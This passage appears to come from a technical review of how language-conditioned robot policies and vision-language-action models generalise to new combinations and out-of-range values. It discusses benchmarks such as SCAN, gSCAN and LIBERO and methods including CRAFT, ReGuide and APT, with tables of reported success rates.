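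Recent language models still do badly on a much simpler length test. SCAN has commands but no scene, and its length split tests models on longer action sequences than those in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reports results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each trained in three ways. The table compares the length split with a recombination split built around the phrase "turn left". Scores are the percentage of answers that are fully correct.

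| Training | Llama, length | Qwen, length | Llama, "turn left" | Qwen, "turn left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of correct answers | 11.9 | 18.4 | 69.0 | 78.1 |
| Then reward for a correct answer | 18.5 | 22.7 | 71.5 | 79.1 |
| Then reward with partial credit | 23.4 | 21.8 | 70.7 | 78.8 |

Reward-based training nearly doubled Llama's score on the length split, but it hardly increased the number of commands the model could solve at all. Given ten attempts at each command, all three versions of Llama solved about 24 per cent of them. The extra training mostly made the model more likely to answer correctly on its first attempt.

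Many of the wrong answers were nearly right. On average, Llama's answers matched 92 per cent of the positions in the pattern of actions, although fewer than a quarter were entirely correct. Accuracy fell as the answers grew beyond 24 to 26 actions. Both models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so these scores do not show what the best current systems can do.

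gSCAN has a similar split, in which Ruis and colleagues test the agent on action sequences longer than those in training. Here the scene makes length harder to interpret. An answer can be long because the target is far away, because a heavy object needs two pushes for each cell, or because an adverb adds turns to every step. Sequence length alone does not show which of these gave the agent trouble. A more informative design would lengthen the answers in one way at a time, for example by placing targets further away while using only plain walking commands.

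### Why the training data do not settle the answer

The numbers 1, 3 and 5 from the counting experiment show why extrapolation is a different kind of problem. The intended rule is that the agent should act n times when the instruction contains the number n. But the following rule fits the training data equally well for any value of k:

f(n) = n + k(n − 1)(n − 3)(n − 5).

The added term is zero whenever n is 1, 3 or 5. At the test numbers, the rule gives these results:

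| n | f(n) | Rounded result if k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 3k | 2 |
| 4 | 4 − 3k | 4 |
| 6 | 6 + 15k | 8 |
| 7 | 7 + 48k | 13 |

An agent that had learned this rule with k = 0.12 would pass every interpolation test and fail every extrapolation test. More practice with 1, 3 and 5 objects could not correct the rule, because it is already right for all of them. A network is unlikely to learn this exact formula, but the same problem arises with more natural rules. A robot trained on distances up to 3 metres might learn to drive until it reaches the tray, or it might learn to do so but stop after 3 metres even if it hasn't reached the tray. Both rules produce the same behaviour in every training episode.

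Interpolation has the same gap in principle, but a mild assumption narrows it. Suppose the correct motor command changes by at most L for each metre of distance. At 2 metres, the nearest training distances are 1.8 and 2.2 metres, so the correct command differs from a known one by at most 0.2L. At 5 metres, the nearest training distance is 3 metres, so the difference can be as large as 2L, ten times as much. The assumption can also fail inside the range, as it does for the valley car when the sign of its engine power flips.

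An agent's inductive bias is everything about its design and training that leads it to learn one rule rather than another when several fit the training data. An extrapolation test therefore measures this bias as well as the data. Kirk and colleagues conclude that standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to extrapolate at all, because there is no reason to expect a policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly. They suggest that four things could help: experience from related environments, a strong inductive bias, explicit assumptions about how the environments vary, and adaptation during the test. Several of the experiments on physical values and goals try one of these.

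### Mass, length, gravity and controller gain

Almost all the evidence on physical values comes from agents that do not follow language. In the experiments by Packer, Ndir, Chapman and their co-workers, the agent learns a control task from its reward and receives any varying goal as a number. These results show whether a motor skill still works when the physics changes, but not whether an agent would still understand its instruction.

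In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues modified six control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated cheetah run. Each task has a default version with fixed physics, a random version that draws every physical value from an interval around the default, and an extreme version that draws every value from just below or just above that interval. With two physical values, the random version covers a rectangle and the extreme version covers four boxes at the rectangle's corners.

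An agent trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one faces several out-of-range values at once. This shows how the agent copes with rare and difficult conditions, but not which value caused a failure or whether the agent could have coped with one at a time.

Packer and colleagues found that extrapolation was harder than interpolation. They also compared two standard learning algorithms with versions designed to generalise. EPOpt trains the agent on the episodes where it did worst, and RL² uses a memory to adapt to the current physics. The standard algorithms generalised better overall. EPOpt helped only on tasks with continuous actions, when combined with one of the two algorithms and one of the two network designs. RL² was hard to train and never performed as well as the others. Simply varying the physics in training was enough for fairly good interpolation.

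Ndir and colleagues also studied adaptation, using a network that infers the physics from the agent's recent movements. They compared two ways to train it. In the separate method, the network first learns to predict the next state and then stays fixed while the policy learns. In the joint method, the network and the policy learn together. They did ten training runs per method and tested each run on 20 episodes at each test value.

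| Task | Value that changes | Joint, inside | Joint, outside | Separate, inside | Separate, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | time between steps | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | length | 1.01 | −0.03 | 0.47 | −0.48 |
| Car in a valley | engine power | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Four-legged robot | mass of the torso | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

A random agent scores 0, and an agent trained only on the default physics scores 1. On the pendulum, the jointly trained agent does as well as the default-physics agent inside the training range and slightly worse than a random agent outside it. The joint method is better on three tasks and clearly worse on the car.

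For the cart and the four-legged robot, the scores suggest that agents performed no worse outside the training range, but the scoring method could hide a decline. Ndir and colleagues measure both reference agents separately at each test value. If the reference agent trained on default physics gets worse as the robot becomes heavier, another agent can get worse at the same rate and keep a score of 1.

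The scores are also interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. Each task has six test values outside the range, so each supplies about 17 per cent of the results. An agent could fail completely at the most extreme value without any effect on its score, because those failures would all fall in the discarded worst quarter. A plot of raw performance at each value avoids both problems.

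Telling the agent the exact physical value does not reliably help either. On the four-legged robot, agents that received the mass as an input did much worse than agents that had to infer it. The agents given the mass had already done badly during training, so unfamiliar masses cannot be the only cause.

In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) train an agent in a single context, so every other value is outside its range. They state the assumptions their method needs: the agent observes the context, the physics and reward change smoothly with it, and the agent knows the rates of change. The method uses these rates to work out what would have happened in a nearby context. For example, if an object falls for 0.05 seconds, raising gravity from 10 to 11 metres per second squared adds 0.05 metres per second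 to its speed. One step recorded under normal gravity can therefore be used to create an artificial step under stronger gravity, and the agent trains on both.

For a fixed policy that itself changes smoothly, and with some further conditions, Chapman and colleagues prove that

error ≤ K · ‖c − c₀‖²,

where the error is in the estimated return, ‖c − c₀‖ is the distance from the training context and K depends on the task. Doubling the distance therefore makes the bound four times as large. They checked this in a small grid world where the agent may slip off a cliff, and found that the error did grow with roughly the square of the distance.

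In the control tasks, the method performed about as well as training in real nearby contexts and usually better than training in c₀ alone. At target speeds from 0 to 2, a simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed did nearly as well as it had in training, but above 2.6 the agent without artificial data did best. The method also cannot handle an abrupt change, such as a switch that reverses every motor command, because no rate of change describes it.

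Among these studies of physical values, only Yang, Finn and Sadigh's *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) used an agent that follows language. They trained a VLA to wipe a whiteboard, insert a USB plug, open a tap and throw a block under several types of controller, with four gain settings for each type. They then tested it on four new pairs of gains, where it succeeded in 52 per cent of trials, compared with 28.5 per cent for a VLA trained on the same demonstrations without information about the controller.

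This result is not evidence of zero-shot extrapolation, because the VLA received three recorded demonstrations made with the test controller before each trial, which showed it both the commands and the resulting movements. The researchers also describe the result as interpolation. They do not list the training gains, so it is unclear how far any test pair lies from them.

The experiment shows why a change in a physical value, such as the stiffness of a robot's arm, can be difficult for an agent even when the instruction stays the same. With a compliant arm, a robot that presses on the whiteboard succeeds in 80 to 90 per cent of wiping trials, while one that traces the surface cautiously succeeds in only 15 to 25 per cent. With a stiff arm, pressing creates too much force, and tracing succeeds in 75 to 85 per cent of trials. An agent that has practised only with compliant arms would need a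 different strategy for a stiff one, and it could not find that strategy by making its usual movements a little stronger or weaker.

### Goals outside the training region

Jung and colleagues tested agents on goals outside the region covered by demonstrations. They specified each goal as coordinates or an angle and left language goals to future work. In most tasks, the training goals lie on one side of a line and the test goals on the other. The table shows success rates in per cent for agents that see camera images, with a standard policy on the left and the new method, Bilinear Flow Policy, on the right. The first five tasks are simulated.

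| Task | Training goals | Test goals | Standard, inside | Standard, outside | New, inside | New, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | x from 0 to 0.3 m | x from −0.3 to 0 m | 94 | 34 | 99 | 83 |
| Move a ball, fixed start | x and y from 0 to 0.3 m | x and y from −0.3 to 0 m | 94 | 21 | 100 | 99 |
| Move a ball, varied start | same | same | 95 | 17 | 99 | 54 |
| Rotate a pen | roll from 0.2 to 1 radian | roll from −0.3 to 0 radians | 99 | 50 | 98 | 78 |
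| Pick up a cube | x and y from 0 to 0.1 m | x and y from −0.1 to 0 m | 94 | 45 | 96 | 88 |
| Put a mug on a plate, real robot | one part of the table | another part | 86 | 18 | 98 | 51 |
| Insert a pipette, real robot | 10 holes of a 32-hole rack | the other 22 | 83 | 18 | 97 | 50 |

Across all seven simulated settings, the standard policy averaged 91 per cent inside the training region and 30 per cent outside it, while the new method averaged 97 and 79 per cent. Jung and colleagues also mapped the real robot's successes and failures with the mug, and failures became more common as the plate moved further from the training region.

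With the mug and the pipette, the standard policy frequently failed to grasp the object, even though the object started in the same position as in training. The unfamiliar goal coordinates apparently disrupted the grasp, a step where the goal should not yet have mattered.

The new method turns extrapolation into a form of recombination by representing each new situation as an anchor, which is a situation from the demonstrations, plus a shift. Suppose the training goals run from 0 to 0.3 metres and the new goal is at −0.2. The agent can take a training goal at 0.05 as its anchor and add a shift of −0.25. The same shift occurs between training goals, such as from 0.28 to 0.03, so only the combination of anchor and shift is new.

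The method assumes that the required shift resembles shifts in the training data and that a fairly simple mathematical relation connects anchor, shift and action. Under these and some technical conditions, Jung and colleagues prove that the error outside the region is at most a constant times the error inside it. The first assumption limits how far the method can extrapolate. Training goals from 0 to 0.3 metres differ by at most 0.3, so a goal at −0.4 would require a larger shift than any in training. The simulated cube and ball tests stop at −0.3, the farthest goal in that direction that a shift of 0.3 can reach.

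Their results also show that performance inside the region can be a poor guide to performance outside it. Varying the ball's starting position lowered the new method's success by only one point inside the region but by 45 points outside. In another comparison, a more powerful network raised the new method's success outside the region from 59 to 69 per cent but lowered the standard policy's from 30 to 20 per cent. All these versions scored between 94 and 99 per cent inside the region, so they had evidently learned rules that agreed on the training goals but differed beyond them.

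A designer who knows how actions should change with the goal can build that knowledge into the policy. For example, if the whole scene rotates, the robot's movements should rotate with it. A policy built this way averaged 78 per cent outside the region when it received exact positions from the simulator, but only 42 per cent with camera images.

### Which tests are hardest?

Kirk and colleagues, who build on a 2021 paper by Ke and colleagues, give an expected order of difficulty. From easiest to hardest, with examples from the tray task, it runs:

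1. Interpolation on an ordered dimension, such as a distance in the gap between two training distances.
2. Unseen combinations of familiar values where at least one dimension is unordered, such as a red cup.
3. Extrapolation on an ordered dimension, such as a distance of 5 metres.
4. Extrapolation on an unordered dimension, such as an object type that never occurred in training.

Within each kind, a test becomes harder as more dimensions take out-of-range or newly combined values. A wider training range makes extrapolation easier, even when the test values still fall outside it. A robot that has stacked two, three and four blocks should be better prepared to stack seven than a robot that has stacked only four. More training episodes help only up to a point, because repeating the same contexts adds no variety.

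The SCAN scores fit this order, since both language models did far better on the "turn left" split than on longer answers. But the agent of Yu and colleagues handled new object words about as well as new word pairs, because it had practiced answering questions. The order also fails for gSCAN agents, which usually score 0 on the south-west test even though it only requires recombination, and for the robots with the anchor method, which succeeded on most goals outside their training region. It is reasonable to expect this order from an agent without special help, but an assumption that suits the task can change it.

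## Can current robot models follow instructions that recombine what they were trained on?

A VLA starts with a vision-language model that has already learned from images and text what a cup looks like and what "red" means. An agent trained from scratch still has to learn these things. In many VLA designs, a second network called the action expert turns the vision-language model's output into movements.

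A research team then fine-tunes the VLA by training it further on demonstrations of the team's own tasks. Some teams record the demonstrations by steering the arm with hand controls, while others use a program to steer it. Each moment of a demonstration gives one training example, containing the camera images, the instruction and the movements that came next. In a test, the VLA predicts a short sequence of movements, carries out part of it, and then predicts again from new camera images. In the cube-and-plate experiment of Yang and colleagues, the VLAs predict 20 steps at a time and execute ten.

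The demonstrations contain far more images than instructions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on 273,465 video frames that covered only 40 tasks, in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that this imbalance encourages shortcuts, because a model can learn to predict the movements from the images and largely ignore the instruction.

### What a LIBERO score measures

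Some earlier robot research separated easier tests from harder ones. *VIMA* (2022) introduced VIMA-Bench, which has four graded levels of generalisation. On two of the four tasks at the top level, three comparison models scored at most 2 per cent at every size from 2 million to 200 million parameters.

Most VLA research now relies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns new tasks without losing old ones. VLA researchers mainly use four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot picks up a bowl from different places. In Object, it puts groceries in a basket. The Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, and the Long tasks have several steps.

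The usual test, LIBERO, repeats the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal stay the same, and only the starting positions change slightly. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* reports that the regions where objects can start are 2 to 5 centimetres wide. A LIBERO score therefore measures interpolation. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, averages 97.5 per cent on LIBERO.

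Zhou and colleagues found behaviour that such scores had hidden. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for its usual spot, which was now empty. The robot also moved almost the same way when the instruction was replaced with text such as "xxx". This last result is hard to interpret because "xxx" has no correct response, but LIBERO-PRO also includes tasks that ask for a different object in the same scene. In tests by Xu and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded on 0 or 1 per cent of these in every suite, while π0 (its predecessor) and OpenVLA (an open-source VLA) never succeeded.

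*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the tasks: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, scored 97.1 per cent on the original tasks. Its score fell to 59.7 per cent with a moved camera and 37.2 per cent with a different starting pose, but only to 81.5 per cent with reworded instructions.

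Rewording seems to have hurt OpenVLA-OFT little because the model ignored the instruction, rather than because it understood language well. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the model did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they instead asked for another object in the scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

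Newer models score higher under the seven changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a total of 84.6 per cent for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for its own model. However, these changes mostly affect how a familiar task looks or where it starts, so a high total does not show that a model can carry out a new combination.

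### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

In the recombination test of *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, a simulated arm has to grasp an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker or a Rubik's cube. The researchers tested SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, on the held-out object-region pairings. The scores are percentages of 100 episodes.

| Result | Seen pairings | Held-out pairings |
|---|---|---|
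| Grasped the named object | 44 | 0 |
| Ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100 | 2 |
| Grasped any object at some point | 57 | 31 |

Random choice among the five objects would be right about 20 per cent of the time. SmolVLA reached the right object in only 2 per cent of episodes, so it was not guessing. It probably went to a region where the named object had stood in training. The arm had practised grasping other objects in every region, so distance was not the problem.

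The researchers also varied how far the objects could stray from their usual places, this time training the model separately for each condition.

| Model | Starting area of each object | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
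| SmolVLA | anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5 | anywhere on the table | 6 | 15 | 16 |

They conclude that the models keep their grasping skill but increasingly fail to choose the right object. The held-out pairings support this better than the second table does. With areas of 12 × 16 centimetres, SmolVLA always ended up near the named object but grasped it in only 41 per cent of episodes, so its failures there were in grasping. With a single object placed anywhere on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15 per cent of episodes, even though there was no other object to choose.

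When objects could be placed anywhere, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 hardly helped. SmolVLA stayed at 1 or 2 per cent, and π0.5 rose from 4 to 6 per cent. The π0.5 scores may understate what that model can do, because the researchers trained only its action expert.

### One change at a time

Zhang and colleagues took tasks from LIBERO and changed one thing in each. Some tasks had a new destination, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove instead of on the rack. Others had a new target, such as putting the cream cheese, instead of the bowl, on the plate. The robot also had to do familiar tasks in a new scene, such as putting the soup in the basket on a different table, and handle objects that were never targets in the four training suites. The researchers placed the objects where the arm had already worked in that scene, so the new tasks would not require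 an unfamiliar reach.

Each kind of change had four tasks, and every model attempted each task from the same 50 starting positions. The table gives success rates in per cent. GR00T N1.7 is a VLA from NVIDIA.

| Model | Original tasks | New destination | New target | New scene | Unseen object | All changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 | 49.5 | 39.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 20.6 |
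| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 34.5 | 14.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| π0 | 86.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 27.0 | 8.5 |

The tasks in the last column mix recombination with extrapolation, because an unseen object is a new value. Without those tasks, π0.5 averages 35.5 per cent and the other models average between 2 and 16 per cent.

Unseen objects were the easiest change for four of the five models, which is surprising because a new category should be harder than a new combination. The result is mostly due to one task, in which a white bowl replaced a black one and the old routine still worked. π0.5 succeeded in all 50 attempts at that task but in only 49 of 150 attempts at the other three. The white bowl task also accounts for 47 of π0's 54 successes with unseen objects.

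X-VLA and GR00T failed every time on the new-scene tasks, even though the instructions were the same as in training, which suggests that language is only part of the problem.

A model can also fail at a familiar pairing of object and destination when the scene changes. Yang and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeds 97 per cent of the time in the Goal scene, where the training data include putting a black bowl on the stove. In the Spatial scene, where the bowl always went onto a plate in training, π0.5 put it on the stove in only one of 50 attempts. One of the model's best results was putting the bowl in an open drawer in the Goal scene, which it did in 42 of 50 attempts. That pairing was not entirely new, though, because one of the Goal training tasks is to open the drawer and put the bowl inside.

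Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on publicly released models trained on LIBERO. They used the Goal scene and five unseen object-destination pairs, leaving out pairs that might be physically difficult. They also recorded what the robot did when it failed. The scores are again percentages.

| Model | Six trained pairs | Five unseen pairs | Did a trained task with the named object | Did a trained task with the named destination |
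|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.4 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 2.8 |
| π0-FAST | 88.8 | 19.5 | 41.9 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 94.6 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 48.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 25.5 |

The last two columns describe failures on the unseen pairs. When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, for instance, π0.5 sometimes put the bottle on the rack. π0.5 usually handled the right object, while π0 more often went to the right destination with the wrong object.

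Three instructions appear in both studies. When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, π0.5 scored 66 per cent in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and 77 per cent in those by Yang and colleagues. It scored 48 and 52 per cent for the wine bottle on the plate, and 18 and 25 per cent for the cream cheese on the plate. GR00T's scores differed much more between the studies. In one they were 42, 12 and 20 per cent, in the same order, and in the other they were almost zero for all three instructions. Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned GR00T themselves, so the way a team fine-tunes a model may affect how well it recombines what it was trained on, even when scores on the trained tasks are similar.

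### Training on changed instructions

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on matching colours and tested on mismatched ones. One version of the task used only cubes and plates, and the other added a button to press at the end. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, CRAFT, which also trains the model on changed instructions. The table shows success rates in per cent.

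| Model and task | Ordinary, trained | Ordinary, unseen | CRAFT, trained | CRAFT, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, cube and plate | 100 | 8.4 | 99.0 | 84.2 |
| π0, cube and plate | 100 | 2.8 | 94.0 | 64.3 |
| GR00T N1.7, cube and plate | 98.8 | 1.1 | 99.0 | 72.1 |
| π0.5, with button | 100 | 0.7 | 99.7 | 62.6 |
| π0, with button | 99.7 | 0.3 | 95.3 | 40.7 |
| GR00T N1.7, with button | 97.7 | 1.1 | 99.3 | 31.9 |

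On a real robot with π0.5, ordinary fine-tuning and CRAFT each succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at the trained combinations. On unseen combinations, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts and CRAFT in 43 of 60.

The simulated test is harder than a change of colours alone because it also requires new movements. Each cube starts in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate, so the demonstrations only show the robot carrying cubes short distances within one quarter. To pair a cube with a plate of a different colour, the robot must carry it to another quarter, which it has never practised. CRAFT's success shows that the models can learn to carry cubes between quarters without a demonstration.

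The unseen scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same test episodes both to choose each model's best saved version and to score it. They did this for every method, so it does not explain the large difference between ordinary fine-tuning and CRAFT.

Scores also depend on which weights the team updates. For the ordinary scores in the table, the team updated the whole model. When Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the vision-language model instead of changing the original ones, π0.5 scored 46.3 per cent on the unseen cube-and-plate pairs. With the vision-language model frozen, it scored 21.1 per cent. Full fine-tuning may therefore overwrite useful knowledge in π0.5. But π0 and GR00T scored no more than 3 per cent with any of these options, so protecting the original weights is not enough in general.

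CRAFT takes an image from a demonstration in which the robot is about to pick up the blue cube, and changes the instruction to "pick the red cube and place it on the yellow plate". Nobody has recorded the right movement for this image and instruction. Another demonstration shows the robot picking up a red cube, but the arm and the cubes are in different positions, so CRAFT cannot simply copy the movement.

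The network produces two sets of features. One represents the skill the robot needs now and depends on both the image and the instruction. The other represents the current situation and depends only on the image. CRAFT combines the skill features from the changed instruction with the situation features from the red-cube demonstration, then trains the network to predict the movement recorded in that demonstration. This teaches the network that the changed instruction calls for the skill of picking up the red cube.

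Other changes to the instruction affect only a later step. If the robot is picking up the blue cube and the plate in the instruction is changed to a yellow one, the recorded movement is still correct. Training on these examples teaches the network to keep picking up the blue cube whichever plate the instruction mentions.

π0.5 needed both kinds of example. With changes to the current step alone, it scored 14.7 per cent on unseen cube-and-plate pairs. With changes to later steps alone, it scored 0.4 per cent, and with both, 84.2 per cent. A likely reason is that "blue plate" in the original instructions also predicted which cube to pick up, and only the changes to later steps directly break this link. CRAFT has two important limits: every skill must occur in the demonstrations, and the order of the steps must stay fixed.

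### Moving the arm to the right object

Zhang and colleagues left the trained VLA unchanged and added a controller called ReGuide that steps in during the test. A separate module supplies the positions of the named object and its destination. ReGuide uses the VLA's planned movements to predict which object the arm is heading for. If that is the wrong object, the approach stalls, or the gripper is at an unsuitable angle, ReGuide moves the arm to a position near the right object, chosen from the demonstrations, and then returns control to the VLA. It can step in again while the robot carries the object.

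With ReGuide, π0.5 went from 39.0 to 94.5 per cent on the changed tasks, scoring at least 93 per cent on every kind of change. OpenVLA-OFT rose from 14.0 to 70.8 per cent and GR00T from 13.0 to 69.1 per cent. Scores on the original tasks changed by less than one point. These results depend on exact object positions from the simulator. When ReGuide instead located the objects with a camera and depth sensor, π0.5 scored 87.5 per cent.

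On a real robot, π0.5 alone succeeded in 7 of 80 attempts at new pairings, and with ReGuide it succeeded in 73 of 80. Twenty of those attempts involved pushing an object towards a new destination, and successes on these rose from 0 to 20. But ReGuide moves the arm along the line of the push, so this part of the improvement is weak evidence of π0.5's own skills.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested those skills more directly by moving the arm once to a good starting position near the named object and then giving π0.5 no further help. On eight changed tasks, the robot grasped the right object in 383 of 400 attempts, compared with 258 from the normal starting position. It completed the whole task in 266 attempts, compared with 136. In one task, moving the arm raised successful grasps from 0 to 50 out of 50, but the robot still never got the soup into the basket. The robot could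 still grasp objects in the changed scenes but had trouble carrying them to their destination.

The VLA also does more than close the gripper. When the researchers replaced its movements after the handover with a fixed routine that lowered and closed the gripper, success on the changed tasks fell from 94.5 to 38.1 per cent.

ReGuide and CRAFT therefore both suggest that the VLA's main weakness is linking the instruction to the target. In the simulator, ReGuide reads the correct object and destination from the task file instead of relying on the VLA to interpret the instruction. Its success shows that the VLA can often handle the objects once something else has found the target. CRAFT receives no such help during the test, so its success shows that the same demonstrations contain enough information for the VLA to learn the link itself.

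Manual skill still limits some models. In a task with a moka pot, π0.5 succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts with ReGuide, while OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T succeeded in two each. These two models usually moved the arm to the pot but could not grasp it reliably. To separate such failures from failures to reach the right target, Zhang and colleagues write the success rate as the chance of reaching the right target multiplied by the chance of completing the task from there.

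Both teams also tested a method called CAG, which compares the movements a model predicts with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised π0.5's score only from 39.0 to 41.4 per cent on the changed tasks and lowered it from 94.0 to 81.4 per cent on the original ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it raised the score of the LoRA version of π0.5 from 46.3 to 66.5 per cent on unseen pairs, but the best result for π0 was 6.8 per cent. CAG can only strengthen whatever influence the instruction already has, which may explain why it helped least where the model had hardly used the instruction.

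Robots can also plan during the test. *World Action Planner* (2026) reports that π0.5 scored 9.6 per cent on five tasks with new combinations. A planner based on a vision-language model scored 42.0 per cent, and a version that also predicted the results of possible actions before choosing one scored 72.0 per cent.

### When π0.5 follows new instructions

Xu and colleagues found that π0.5's performance hardly fell when they changed the instructions it was trained on. They trained a real robot on two tasks: putting items in a storage box and closing it, and putting a named object on a named container. π0.5 succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on each. They then gave it instructions for the two tasks one after the other, with different verbs, different nouns or objects swapped between the tasks. All the objects had appeared in training.

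A robot that ignored the instruction could still succeed when given a new verb, but it would pick up the wrong object after the objects were swapped. This result therefore implies that π0.5 used at least part of the new instruction.

π0.5 did much worse when Xu and colleagues put both tasks into a single instruction. It tended to continue with the first task and tried to put everything in the storage box. The model they trained with their own method, APT, still performed well. APT first trains the action expert on images and movements without any language, then adds the instructions. This order is meant to teach the action expert how to move before it can learn shortcuts that bypass the instructions.

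APT did not solve the problem on LIBERO, however. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks that ask for a different object, its best version scored between 12 and 62 per cent, depending on the suite, while π0.5 scored 0 or 1 per cent. But in tests by Zhang and colleagues, APT averaged 24.4 per cent on the changed tasks, compared with 39.0 per cent for π0.5. None of these comparisons includes π0.7, a newer model in the same family as π0.5.

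The difference between the good results on the real robot and the poor ones on LIBERO may come partly from the training scenes. In the task with named containers, several objects stood on the table, so the robot needed the instruction to know which one to pick up. LIBERO's Goal scene has a similar advantage, because its ten training tasks share the same layout. Zhang and colleagues changed the destination or the target in eight tasks, five of them in that scene. π0.5 succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts in those five tasks and 12 per cent in the other three, APT in 55 and 3 per cent, and GR00T in 18 and 2 per cent. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the warning by Guo and colleagues about training scenes that permit only one task.

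## How much of the combination space must training cover?

π0.5 carried out about half of the unseen object-destination pairs in LIBERO's Goal scene but only 8 per cent of the unseen cube-and-plate pairs in the other test by Yang and colleagues. The two tests differ in several ways, including how far the arm has to carry things, but they also differ in coverage. The demonstrations in the Goal scene take the bowl to four different places and the wine bottle to two. In the cube task, each cube only ever goes to one plate. A recombination score depends on the training cells as well as the agent, so the score alone doesn't show how good the agent is at recombining.

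Changing the training combinations while keeping the test combinations fixed can isolate the effect of coverage. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) uses this design for models that answer questions about images. It reserves 20 per cent of the combinations of object properties for testing and builds easy, medium and hard training sets from the rest, each with fewer combinations than the one before. The test set is the same for all three, so a lower score after training on the hard set cannot be due to harder test items.

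### How quickly the cells multiply

In *Scale Up Strategically*, a simulated robot arm receives instructions such as "grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table". Six verbs, six sizes, six colours and six object types make 1,296 combinations, and five places raise the total to 6,480 instructions. Yang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each trained combination. At that rate, covering every instruction would take 324,000 demonstrations.

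Six well-chosen instructions are enough to include every value. Including every pair of values takes at least 36, because the colours and object types alone form 36 pairs. Most experiments train on a small part of the grid, and the share of cells in training is the obvious measure of their coverage.

*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (Pham, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the share of combinations used in training. Its simulator has four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives, which combine into 256 tasks. The agents receive a code for the task instead of a sentence. The researchers trained a generative model on recorded data from some tasks, used it to produce artificial data for unseen tasks, and trained a policy on that data. With more than 182 training tasks (71 per cent), a generic model produced policies whose average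 return was within 15 per cent of that of policies trained on real data. With 56 tasks (22 per cent), the gap was much larger.

The same share can still mean different amounts of evidence. In their main experiment, Pham and colleagues use only one arm, which leaves 64 tasks, and train on 14 of them, also 22 per cent. They consider this setting harder. The reason is that fewer training tasks cover each pair of values. With 56 training tasks, each of the 16 pairs of an object and an obstacle occurs 3.5 times on average, while 14 tasks cannot include all 16 pairs.

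### The variety of combinations

In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues tested whether variety matters more than the amount of data. Their models answer questions about pictures of coloured blocks and do not act, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents. They built a dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, with 29 held-out attribute pairs, such as "rubber cylinder". Each pair has its own training set of 560,000 pictures with questions, which leaves that pair out of both the pictures and the questions.

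More training data improved the answers about held-out pairs, but they remained worse than the answers about familiar pairs. For the main model, the average gap levelled off at 5 to 6 percentage points. The size of the gap depended on how many combinations the two properties could form.

| Held-out pair | Possible combinations of the two properties | What the first word still occurs with | What the second word still occurs with |
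|---|---|---|---|
| large rubber | 4 | 1 material | 1 size |
| rubber cylinder | 6 | 2 shapes | 1 material |
| cyan rubber | 16 | 1 material | 7 colours |
| cyan cylinder | 24 | 2 shapes | 7 colours |

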